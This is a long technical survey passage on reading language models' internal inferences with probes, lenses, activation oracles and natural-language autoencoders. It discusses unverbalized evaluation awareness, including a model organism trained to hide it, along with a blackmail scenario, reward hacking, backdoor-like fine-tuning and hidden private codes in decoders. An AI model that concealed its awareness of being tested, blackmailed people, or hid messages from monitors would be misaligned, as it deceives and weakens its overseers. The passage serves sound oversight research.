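The best-known probes for facts about the user come from Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), who wanted to show people what a chatbot assumes about them, in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. Few real conversations are labeled with the user's attributes, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 Chat play users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. This produced 13,900 conversations, averaging 7.5 turns.

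Chen and colleagues then added the start of a chatbot reply, "I think the age of this user is", and trained logistic probes on Llama 2 Chat 13B's activations at the last token of that text. They used similar sentences for the other attributes. The probes were 94% to 98% accurate on held-out conversations. Accuracy was generally higher in deeper layers, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that the probes relied on more than the raw text.

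*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports a simple check. A classifier that used only the frequencies of words and short character sequences, with no language model at all, did about as well on the same conversations:

| Attribute | Probe | Word and character frequencies | Steering success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 92% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 96% | 97% |

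The user's turns alone were enough for this, so the clues lie in how the role-playing models write. A model told to be a teenager may well mention school in every conversation. These accuracies therefore can't establish that Llama 2 represents its user, though the result doesn't rule it out.

The last column comes from a different experiment, whose results word frequencies can't explain. Chen and colleagues trained a second set of probes at the end of the user's message, without the added sentence. These were slightly less accurate, at 91% to 96%. They then added each probe's direction to the activations in layers 20 to 29 while the model answered 30 questions per attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. GPT-4 tried to match answers produced with opposite settings to those settings, and "success" is the share it matched correctly. Using the first set of probes instead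 gave only 80% to 93% success. In one case the chatbot had listed direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but with the user set to low socioeconomic status it claimed that there were no direct flights. So the model can use such information, although adding a direction to its activations doesn't show that it had inferred anything beforehand.

Adding the sentence "I think the age of this user is" for the model to complete may also lead it to work out an age it would otherwise never have considered. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses an even more direct prompt. After a user describes lifting heavy weights at the gym, the model has to fill in the gender field of a Wikipedia-style information box. This is useful for tracing which neurons contribute to the guess, but it can't show whether the model would have guessed without being asked. Applying probes at the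 end of the user's own message avoids this problem.

Chen and colleagues also tested their dashboard with 19 people. After six turns, it was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. Always guessing "adult, college-educated, female" would have done better, at about 86%, because all the participants had degrees, 17 were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women. Averaged over all turns, the dashboard was right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%).

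A probe for a model's conclusions should be judged by whether it matches what the model inferred, even when the model is wrong about the user. One man saw that the dashboard listed him as a woman while the chatbot was suggesting dresses, so the probe had apparently read the model's mistaken inference correctly. Chen and colleagues saw this several times. These cases are better evidence for the probes than the accuracy figures, because the readout matched the chatbot's behaviour even though it didn't match the true label.

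Later work has moved away from fully role-played conversations. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) trains probes on short user introductions and adds race to the attributes. It also studies stereotyped hints, such as a liking for beer to suggest that the user is male. OLMo and Gemma sometimes gave answers that clearly depended on the user's age but didn't mention that age, which makes age an intermediate conclusion in the strict sense.

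The probes do much worse on real conversations. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) tests them using macro F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and weights every group equally. In Gemma's later layers, probes beat both simple baselines for most attributes, but their scores generally stayed below 0.3. The scores are low partly because the groups are uneven in size, and they aren't directly comparable with Chen and colleagues' accuracies. The text may also lack the information needed to infer these attributes. When the researchers asked Kimi, a much larger model, to guess them on another set of conversations, it did better than always naming the largest group for only gender and English proficiency.

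### Who has which property

A probe for "nurse" can show that a text mentions a nurse, but not who the nurse is. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, wanted to recover whole statements, such as that Greg is a nurse and Laura a physicist. They used Tulu 2 13B, a version of Llama 2, and texts about two people, each with a name, country, occupation and favourite food.

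The first probes were ordinary ones for each category. The country probe has one direction for each country, which is the average activation for that country minus the average over all countries. At each token, the probe returns the country whose direction has the highest inner product with the activation, or nothing if every inner product falls below a threshold.

To connect the pieces, Feng and colleagues built on an earlier finding about how models keep track of pairs. In "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru.", the activation at each name or country is roughly a sum of two parts:

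h(Alice) = content(Alice) + tag₁  h(Laos) = content(Laos) + tag₁′

h(Bob) = content(Bob) + tag₂  h(Peru) = content(Peru) + tag₂′

The tags show which items belong together. A name's tag isn't equal to its country's tag, so the researchers needed a way to match them. They moved the tags of Alice and Bob to their midpoint, did the same for the two countries, and asked the model who lives where. It could now only guess, so the average probability of a right answer, F, was 0.5. Then they looked for a small change x to the names and a small change y to the countries that together would raise F. The matrix of second derivatives,

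H = ∂²F / ∂x ∂y

shows which directions in the names pair with which directions in the countries. The 50 strongest of its 5,120 dimensions were enough to swap the pairs. From them, Feng and colleagues computed a similarity score between any two activations. Their method assigns each country, occupation and food to the name with the highest similarity.

The category probes were trained only on simple template sentences, and the method was then tested on short stories and Spanish translations. The table shows the overlap between the recovered and the true statements (the number in both lists divided by the number in at least one). The middle column shows the result of asking the model directly, for comparison.

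| Text | Asking the model | Propositional probes |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Short stories | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Templates after "Always answer the opposite." | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Spanish stories, model fine-tuned to answer wrongly | 0.00 | 0.68 |

In the last two rows, the model gives wrong answers, but its activations still encode much of what the text states. The fine-tuned case is more relevant to oversight because it imitates a backdoor, a trained-in flaw that appears only on certain inputs. But in that case, the probes recovered all six statements in only 9% of the stories.

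A test of gender bias gave a weaker result. The texts stated the gender of two people in stereotypically male or female jobs. When a text went against the stereotype, accuracy fell for both the model's answers and the probes, but much less for the probes. Feng and colleagues conclude that bias affects both how the model links a person to a gender and how it later answers. A probe that reads the link can therefore avoid only the errors made in answering.

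These texts state every fact, so the method recovers stated facts, not ones the model inferred. It also needs a fixed list of 14 to 60 values for each category. When a text includes three people, the similarity score no longer clearly separates the second from the third.

### A danger the user has not mentioned

A vocabulary lens can sometimes show an inference about the user's situation without any labelled data. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' prompts, the user mentions 8000 mg of acetaminophen, about twice the usual daily limit for an adult. The Jacobian lens shows "unsafe" and "dangerous" after "8000 mg", while the model is still reading the message. It shows no such assessment there in the base model, which has not yet been trained as an assistant.

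This was one of ten messages in which users innocently describe something hazardous, such as sanding old paint without a respirator. For each message, Gurnee and colleagues recorded the best rank that the words "danger", "unsafe", "warning" and "toxic" reached at any token. During the user's message, these words were at or near the top of the lens in the assistant model, but typically not in the base model. They appeared in both models during the reply.

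Taking the best rank over a whole message makes a good rank more likely to occur by chance, and ten messages is a small sample. But the comparison with the base model avoids the problem that undermined the age and gender probes. Both versions read the same words, so the wording alone can't explain why only one shows the danger early. Assistant training may lead the model to assess a message as it reads, because it will soon have to respond.

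### Probes for evaluation awareness

A model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute. When the institute asked Claude Opus 4.6 after an interaction whether it had been a test, the model identified 45.5% of the tests, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned the possibility unprompted only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%. Anyone relying only on what the models said unprompted would have concluded that evaluation awareness had fallen.

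Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) note in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* that asking a model whether it is being tested itself suggests a test. They instead trained difference-of-means probes at all 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B. Their preferred probe, at layer 23, separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length alone, 0.598 for a count of special characters and 0.517 for a random direction. These baselines rule out only the crudest shortcuts. Nguyen and colleagues also chose the best layer on the same dataset they used for these scores, which inflates the probe's score somewhat.

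In existing tests of deception, the probe classified all the prompts about insider trading as test-like, along with 94% of those about deliberate underperformance, but only 37% of those in a set of short, realistic scenarios. If the probe is right, such tests may not show how models behave in ordinary use. However, it also reacted to real users' math questions when they looked like benchmark problems. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same kind of probe to models from 270 million to 70 billion parameters and finds that the signal grows with model size. That trend is ambiguous in the same way, because larger models may also represent the format of a prompt more clearly.

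Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested the ambiguity directly on Llama 3.1 8B. Benchmarks usually have a rigid format, while real users usually write freely. This is the same problem as in the earlier example, where every child asked about homework. Devbunova had another model rewrite real users' requests as benchmark-style questions, and used opening lines from a dialogue benchmark as casual-looking test prompts. The table shows how often each probe classified prompts as evaluations.

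| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual-looking test prompts | 0.0% | 100% |
| Real user requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe clearly responded to the rigid layout rather than the style of the prompts, since rewriting requests in a formal academic tone without that layout had almost no effect. The second probe looks much better, but its test prompts came from the same four sources as its training prompts, so it may detect the dialogue dataset or the style of the model that did the rewriting instead of evaluation. Neither probe flagged any prompts from two well-known safety benchmarks, which is a serious gap in a tool for checking safety tests.

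Another way to reduce the influence of format is to train on pairs of prompts that differ only in the situation they describe. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) used 16 such pairs. In each pair, the model is told "You are talking to a real user" in one prompt and that it is talking to an AI evaluator in the other. In all six open models tested, the resulting direction separated real conversations from an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But at several other layers it did worse than chance, especially in the Olmo models. In Nemotron 49B, the AUROC at the last token was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and near chance afterwards. The high early score probably reflects wording, because an early activation holds little information beyond the word at its own position.

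Heidari and colleagues also checked whether the probe predicts which replies mention a test, and found that it barely does. The correlation was below 0.19 in every model and mostly no better than for a random direction. A working probe could still give this result, because unspoken awareness need not match what models write, and at least 93.9% of the replies showed no sign of awareness, so few examples were available. But the correlation would also be weak if the probe measured something else.

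### A score from two words

Gurnee and colleagues tried measuring evaluation awareness without training a probe. They had found "fake" and "fictional" in the lens during the blackmail scenario, where suppressing such signals changed what the model did. For a more systematic measure, they combined two words into a score:

score = mean log p("fictional", "simulation") − mean log p(100 control words)

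Here p is the Jacobian lens's probability, and the control words are unrelated nouns such as "recipe" and "guitar". The score is averaged over the middle layers. Subtracting the control words removes changes that affect all words alike.

They compared the lens score with a decoder that describes activations in free text. Across about 94,000 positions at the start of Claude Opus 4.6's turns in audit transcripts, the decoder had flagged 198, or 0.2%, as showing unspoken awareness of a test. The lens score separated these from 594 others with an AUC of 0.853. The two methods agree fairly strongly, but they use the same activations and could share mistakes, and neither establishes whether the model was actually aware of a test.

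Two further checks don't depend on the decoder's flags. Steering the model towards "test" raised the score on all six evaluation sets tried, and steering it towards "ordinary conversation" lowered it. When the researchers rewrote test prompts to sound like real use without changing the task, the average score fell on all eleven sets, significantly on eight. The rewrites changed wording as well as realism, but the same kind of edit moved the free-text decoder's measurements in the same direction.

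The score is less convincing on real traffic. Average scores on the most obvious tests, including blackmail and sycophancy, were two to three units higher than in deployment. If the logarithms are natural, this makes the two words roughly 7 to 20 times more likely relative to the controls. But only ten of sixteen evaluations scored higher on average than real conversations with Claude, and twelve scored higher than real coding sessions. The word "fictional" can also appear because a user is discussing a novel. Gurnee and colleagues present the score as a proof of concept and suggest adding more words and using a language model to filter out such cases. Without these changes, a threshold low enough to catch most tests would also flag many ordinary conversations.

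### Testing the readouts against a known label

None of these studies has a record of whether the model recognised a given prompt as a test. A model can mistake a benchmark question for an ordinary request, and a real user can be testing the model. Donnelly and colleagues therefore built a model organism, a model trained to have a known property so that researchers can test detection methods on it.

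Researchers trained Qwen3.5 27B on 164,470 synthetic documents about a fictional family of models that print the sign § whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it to stop discussing tests or the sign in its reasoning. The resulting model seldom writes about being tested but often prints § in its reply when a prompt looks like a test. How often it prints the sign depends strongly on what it believes about its situation. When the system prompt stated that the interaction was not an evaluation, the model printed § less than 1% of the time on every set of prompts in that comparison. On the safety benchmark HarmBench, stating that it was an evaluation raised the rate from 5.0% to 94.3%.

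To keep the detection methods from learning what § means, the researchers fitted them on the original Qwen model. They then read the new model's activations before § appeared and tried to predict whether it would. These are the AUCs just before the model begins its reasoning, where the methods did best:

| Prompts | Best probe | Best lens score | Anthropic's lens score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.676 |
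| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.542 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.519 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.446 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.531 |

The BBH row is weak evidence because its prompts start with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts § with an AUC of 0.973. Without BBH, the medians fall to 0.527 for the probe and 0.657 for the best lens score. Even these medians overstate performance, since they come from the best of ten probes and the best of 22 lens scores. A free-text decoder did no better overall.

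This test is harder in one respect than Donnelly and colleagues suggest. They consider it easy because the model reacts to conspicuous cues, but when the system prompt doesn't state whether the interaction is a test, the model prints § almost always on multiple-choice exam questions (99.7% on MMLU) and rarely on harmful requests. By contrast, safety benchmarks are where the original Qwen model most often writes that a request may be probing its intentions. Because § mainly marks prompts that look like exam questions, a probe that correctly detected suspicion about a harmful request could be scored as wrong. Fitting the methods on a different version of the model may also have reduced their accuracy. The low scores are therefore partly a result of the test, but a method that works only when fitted with the right labels for the right model would be hard to use on a new one.

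One of the directions that predicted § least well in this test was also the most effective for steering. It came from pairs of prompts that state whether the model is being tested or deployed. On WildChat its AUC for predicting § was 0.477, slightly worse than chance. But adding it to the activations raised the rate of § from 14.8% to 37.5%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 0.9%. Heidari and colleagues similarly found that steering models along their direction made the models mention tests more often, even though the direction hardly predicted when they would. A large push along such a direction probably acts much like a system prompt that announces a test. In ordinary use, activations vary along the same direction for many other reasons, which can hide whatever the model has concluded about being tested.

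## Describing an activation in free text

A free-text decoder feeds an activation to a language model, which describes it in sentences. It doesn't need a variable chosen in advance, as a probe does, and it can show how concepts are related, which a lens can't. But it can also write a convincing description of something the activation doesn't contain.

### Patchscopes and activation oracles

Patchscopes (2024), the method used to find bridge entities in the two-hop experiments, needs no training. Each reading requires only pasting an activation into a second prompt and having the model generate one short continuation. However, the model was never trained to process a middle-layer vector in place of a word.

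Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models for this job. An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about activations. Its input might be "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", where the first three question marks are placeholders for three activations. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add each activation v to the placeholder's own vector h, scaled to the same length:

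h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The training set had about a million examples of three kinds. In some, the oracle answered questions about a system prompt, such as what tone the prompt set for the assistant. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, it predicted up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the ones whose activations it received. Training took 10 hours of H100 graphics-card time for Qwen3-8B and 90 hours of H200 time for Llama 3.3 70B.

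One test used 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. The margin was smaller, 59% to 52%, when the task was to recover an instruction hidden in encoded text. On one of the three secret-keeping tasks, methods that only prompt the model and read its replies beat the oracle.

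Oracles do worse on less artificial problems. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the oracles couldn't reliably detect when a model had changed its answer to please the user. They also couldn't identify what a model was confused about when a logic puzzle lacked key information. They did better at explaining why a model had backtracked in its reasoning, but the researchers found by editing the text that the correct answers mostly repeated nearby keywords.

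### Natural-language autoencoders

An oracle learns from questions whose answers researchers already know. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), at Anthropic, removed both the questions and the answers. Their method uses two models, a describer and a rebuilder:

1. The describer is a copy of the model under study. It receives a fixed prompt with the activation h in place of one token, and writes a few short passages about it.
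2. The rebuilder is a second copy, cut off at the layer that h came from. It reads the description, but not h, and outputs a vector ĥ.
3. The squared distance between h and ĥ measures the error. Reinforcement learning trains the describer to write text that leads to small errors, while ordinary regression trains the rebuilder to make better use of that text.

The usual score is the share of variance explained, where h̄ is the average activation:

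variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

A rebuilder that always returned h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

A description can score well without being readable, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the score rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned both models on summaries from Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each text. This gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting point helped keep the text readable. The researchers acknowledge that starting from one model's idea of what another might be thinking introduces unknown biases.

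The method takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript means generating about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover longer transcripts in full.

When a grader used descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations to answer questions about the source texts, its accuracy rose only from 83% to 86% over reinforcement learning. A language model that read the texts themselves would probably score highly too. These results show that the descriptions carry a lot of information about the input, but not whether they reveal conclusions that the input leaves unstated.

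An autoencoder's main advantage over an oracle is that nobody suggests an answer to it. If we ask an oracle whether the model has inferred that the user is Russian, the question makes "yes" more plausible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned some of their describers into oracles and found that simple rewordings of a question changed the scores by about 10%. If an autoencoder's describer mentions Russian unprompted, that is better evidence, but the describer could still have guessed it.

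### How a decoder describes things that are not there

A decoder confabulates when it states something that the activation doesn't support. For example, if an activation encodes only the words "planet fourth from the Sun", the decoder could work out Mars itself, and we would wrongly conclude that the model had already done so. Checking the description against the prompt wouldn't reveal the mistake, because Mars is the right planet. *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, which describes a very similar method, gives the example of a decoder that solves a math problem while describing an activation from halfway through the calculation.

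A decoder can also invent details that are simply false. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, give an example from an autoencoder for a Qwen model. The source text said that Jonn Hart was a stage name and that the singer's real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gave the real name as Kristopher Ellis, then mentioned a Scott Gellell and a Tracy Ellzell. The describer had apparently recovered that someone's real name was coming, and then supplied names that sounded plausible. (Two of the invented surnames end much like the real one, so the activation may have held a trace of its spelling.)

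The rebuilder guards against this only when a false description leads it to produce the wrong vector. If it returns nearly the same vector whichever name the description contains, the describer receives almost no penalty for a false name.

Training the two models together can even make a false name useful. Suppose the describer happens to write "Ellis" slightly more often for celebrity news than for court records. The rebuilder learns from these descriptions, so it starts to treat "Ellis" as a sign of celebrity news. Using the name then reduces the error on such texts, so reinforcement learning makes the describer use it more. After many rounds, "Ellis" has become a private code for celebrity news, but a human reader still takes it for a claim about someone's name.

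Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make the general objection that a good reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation. A library shelfmark similarly identifies a book without describing its contents.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found private codes in small models trained on synthetic stories and marketplace scenes, where the true content of every activation was known. The codes appeared in all five standard training runs. One code used a detail that came later in the text than the activation, so the activation could not have contained it. Dingeto then replaced the rebuilder with one that had never seen the describer's output. For the details that carried codes, the share of claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims kept their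 effect, which suggests that the new rebuilder wasn't simply worse.

Dingeto found different evidence in a full-sized autoencoder released for Qwen 2.5 7B, after changing each of 1,517 specific claims from its descriptions to a false alternative. Only about 2% of the changes noticeably affected the reconstruction, even though the descriptions as a whole led to good reconstructions. The 2% is a lower bound, because a similar check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Dingeto concludes that this autoencoder mostly conveys the gist of a text and that the details are largely missing from the activation.

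Nobody has yet shown that a released autoencoder relies on private codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their descriptions for hidden messages by paraphrasing them, shuffling their parts and translating them into French, and the reconstructions got only slightly worse. This is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording, but weaker evidence against codes made of false facts, because a paraphrase or translation would normally keep the name "Ellis".

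### How often the claims are false

Lek and colleagues had a language model split descriptions from four released autoencoders into single claims and check each against the source text. The text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims, depending on the autoencoder. This very high rate isn't quite an error rate for what the described model was thinking. If a description correctly said that the model suspected a test, for example, the checker would probably have marked that claim as unsupported.

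Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. They therefore advise reading descriptions for repeated themes. This helps with invented names, but less with an inference like Mars, because a describer could repeat the same guess at every token.

Better reconstruction doesn't seem to make descriptions more truthful. In the Claude autoencoders, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. When Lek and colleagues trained autoencoders for three open models, unsupported content increased. One reason may be that the training objective doesn't reward some true statements. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The correct description "horizontal" rules out half of these, but the best guess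 at the vector has the same average squared error as it would with no description.

Lek and colleagues replaced the rebuilder with one that receives a noisy copy of the activation and uses the description to remove the noise. "Horizontal" now helps because it rules out some vectors that are consistent with the noisy copy. For Gemma 3 12B, the new method produced descriptions about as informative as the standard method's, but 61% of their claims were still unsupported or contradicted, compared with 78% for the standard method.

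Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried rewarding true claims directly, using a language model as the judge. Fifty extra training steps with this reward made the claims considerably more accurate, but using it throughout training made the descriptions vague and full of hedges. The judge can only reward claims it can verify from the text, so this method does little to improve claims about conclusions the model hasn't stated.

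### Telling reading from guessing

The cleanest test of a decoder is whether it can report information that it could only have learned from the activations. Karvonen and colleagues invented 100 people, each with a favourite food, sport and so on, and fine-tuned copies of several models on their biographies. They then gave a copy a prompt containing only a person's name, and asked an oracle trained on the original model to answer questions about that person from the copy's activations. The oracles for open models answered about 14% of the questions correctly, compared with about 5% for the untrained baseline. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35% correctly. The oracles therefore read some information from the activations, but not reliably. The fine-tuned models may be part of the problem, because they could recall these facts when asked open-ended questions but did little better than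 chance on yes-or-no versions.

Lek and colleagues tested whether descriptions capture more than the topic, using pairs of texts such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A judge was asked who lent the book, once using the right description and once using the description of the other text. At the start of reinforcement learning, the correct answer was about two to three times as probable with the right description as with the other one. This rose to between three and eleven times within a few hundred updates. Autoencoders therefore learn to convey specific facts, though they also invent others. But the facts they convey correctly are about the text, so a decoder could get them by recovering its words. Researchers call this text inversion, and *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that it makes oracles hard to evaluate too.

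Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to estimate when a book was written, a blogger's age group or an essay writer's native language, giving it either the original text or the autoencoder's descriptions of a few activations. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen did better with the descriptions. Recovering the text can't explain this, since Qwen did worse when given the text itself. However, the describer may have drawn the inference itself, because its training could have made it better than the ordinary chat model at spotting such traits.

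Bazzani and Mossing also asked whether a misleading hint had caused a model's wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. Answering this requires knowing what the model would have done without the hint. Scores on this test rose early in training, but neither further training nor richer inputs improved them. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may hold little information about what the model would have done otherwise. They cite another study in which several activation-based tools, including autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour.

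More training can make the descriptions leave out a model's reasoning. When Qwen answered math problems immediately, the descriptions sometimes included a plausible method, such as "using Vieta's formula". Such methods appeared more often early in training, then less often, although reconstruction kept improving. A description has limited space, and details that help rebuild the vector may displace the intermediate step an auditor wants to see.

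### The oracle lens

Gurnee and colleagues tried to prevent private codes by fixing the rebuilder before training the describer. Their oracle lens builds on the template lens, which gives each word in a list its own direction. They first trained a rebuilder to turn any phrase into such a direction, and froze it. They then used reinforcement learning to train the describer, or oracle, to propose phrases. The reward depends on how closely a weighted sum of the phrases' directions, using no negative weights, matches the activation.

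The rebuilder can't change, so it can't learn from the oracle that "Ellis" means celebrity news. The weights also offer some protection against guesses, because a phrase whose direction is absent from the activation should get a weight near zero. This protection is imperfect because related phrases have similar directions. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that this method produces fewer confabulations than an autoencoder, but they don't present this as a measured result.

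On Claude Haiku 4.5, the oracle lens explains on average 31% of the whitened variance of the activations. Whitening rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, which stops a few large directions from dominating the score. The autoencoders' 60% to 80% was measured without this rescaling, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the oracle lens does reconstruct considerably less. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that it may capture only what the model could readily put into words, while an autoencoder's description is meant to cover everything.

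In the blackmail scenario, where the Jacobian lens showed only fragments of the word "blackmail", the oracle lens returned the phrases "blackmail him by revealing" and "personal leverage over him". At most positions its phrases resemble upcoming text, but at punctuation and line breaks they often read like comments on the situation. At the timestamp of an email announcing that the AI system would be wiped, one phrase was "This would be equivalent to my own deletion". When the researchers let the model continue from that point, it wrote only ordinary text such as "2 hours ago".

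Another developer built an oracle lens for Qwen3.6-27B and tested it on code with bugs that nobody had asked about. *What one activation says about a silent bug* (2026) pairs buggy programs with correct versions, so a decoder gains nothing by guessing "bug" whenever it sees code. After subtracting the results for the correct versions, the lens scored 0.40 on bugs that cause crashes and zero on bugs that produce a wrong value. It missed many bugs, but its false-alarm rate on 24 correct programs was only 0.5%.

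### Eighteen claims about six transcripts

Gurnee and colleagues also compared the Jacobian lens with an autoencoder in a simulated audit. An investigator agent, Claude Opus 4.6, received a transcript from the same model and a list of claims about what the model had been thinking. The agent had to decide whether each claim was true. It could get a readout at any token from one tool: the autoencoder, the Jacobian lens (the top 25 tokens at one layer) or a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation down into a small number of learned features. A language-model judge gave up to ten points per claim, half for the answer and half for the evidence. The researchers ran the investigation ten times, with 18 claims about six transcripts.

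The Jacobian lens matched or slightly beat the autoencoder on four transcripts, which covered the blackmail scenario, a rhyming couplet, a rigged calculator and a model that kept writing an answer it had shown to be wrong. This is impressive for a tool that uses much less compute. However, the best possible score depended on agreeing with the autoencoder, because the correct answers came from the autoencoder study's human analysis, which relied largely on autoencoder readouts.

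In the reward-hacking transcript, the prompt included a formula that rewarded even numbers, the user asked for an odd number, and the model answered 42. The Jacobian lens scored 4.5 on this transcript and the autoencoder scored 10.0. One claim concerned whether the model registered that it had achieved a hidden goal and whether it suspected a test. The lens showed "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", which the investigator called suggestive but inconclusive evidence. A list of words may be too vague to settle a claim like this.

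The language-switching transcript, where the scores were 6.0 and 9.9, is harder to interpret. A distressed user wrote in English about drinking vodka at 3 a.m. while their mother slept in the next room, and the model replied in Russian. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka", the first obvious cue. The Jacobian lens showed no Russian-related words at those positions, so the investigator answered that the model had no representation of Russian there, and lost points.

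Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have independent evidence for part of the autoencoder's account. The model still replied in Russian when they changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five transcripts with different languages, the descriptions mentioned the language of the coming reply well before it began, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. This led the researchers to look for faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in its original language.

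These findings explain why the model switched languages, but they don't establish that it had already inferred "Russian" before it read "vodka". The describer started as a copy of a Claude model, and if that copy was trained on the same faulty data, it could have guessed Russian from the English text alone. A describer built from a copy trained without that data would help decide between these explanations. If it also mentioned Russian before "vodka", the Jacobian lens probably missed a real inference. Otherwise, the lens's result may have been correct but scored as an error.

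## Testing whether a decoded conclusion drives the output

In the language-switching transcript, the autoencoder found "Russian" early and the Jacobian lens did not. Even if both had found it, decoding alone wouldn't have shown that it caused the Russian reply, since a model can hold readable information that it doesn't use. To test whether it did, researchers have to change the activation and check whether the output changes to match.

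### Removing, adding and exchanging a concept

The usual tests all need a direction v for the concept, which can come from a lens or a probe. Ablation removes the concept by subtracting the activation's component along v:

h′ = h − (v·h / v·v) v

If the model's answer depends on the concept, removing the lens direction v should make the answer worse. But the answer may also get worse because the edit has damaged something else. If the answer doesn't change, the model may have another copy of the concept that v misses. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (Nanda, 2026), a public review that Anthropic requested, adds that a lens direction is only an approximation, so removing it probably removes only part of the concept.

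Steering adds the concept instead, with a strength α:

h′ = h + αv

As in the experiments on age and gender, a change in the output shows only that later layers can react to v, not that they were doing so before. Strong steering can also spoil the text. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) steered four small models on open-ended prompts such as "In ten years, I hope to have accomplished". Edits with the logit lens generally brought in the intended topic more often than edits with probes or sparse autoencoders. But the edits often made the text less coherent, and asking for the topic in the prompt worked better.

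Steering is more informative when the concept should affect the output only under certain conditions. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues told a model that someone may have implanted a thought in its activations and asked what it detected. They added the lens direction for a concept such as "lightning" throughout the user's message and began the model's reply with a claim to have detected something. In most trials, the model named the right concept at the point where the reply had to name one. Adding "lightning" didn't make the model write the word earlier in the reply, so the direction does more than raise one word's probability everywhere.

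The most specific test is a swap. Unlike back-patching, which moves a whole activation, it changes only two directions. Suppose a model has inferred "spider" and we want to replace this with "ant". Let v_s be the spider direction and v_t the ant direction, and make them the two columns of a matrix V. The swap is then

c = V†h

h_patched = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V† is the pseudoinverse of V, a substitute for the inverse when a matrix isn't square. Applied to h, it gives the amounts c = (c_s, c_t) of the spider and ant directions whose combination comes closest to h. σ swaps these two amounts, and the part of h outside the two directions stays the same.

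For example, let h = (3, 1, 5), with the spider direction along the first axis and the ant direction along the second. These directions are orthogonal and have length one, so c is (3, 1) and σ(c) is (1, 3). The patched activation is (1, 3, 5).

Multiplying out the formula shows that the swap changes h by (c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s). The swap therefore does almost nothing when the original concept is only slightly stronger than its replacement. It also moves h only along the difference between the two concepts' directions. If the ant direction were (0.6, 0.8, 0), which overlaps heavily with spider, c would be (2.25, 1.25) and the patched activation would be (2.6, 1.8, 5), which is much closer to the original.

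### From spider to ant

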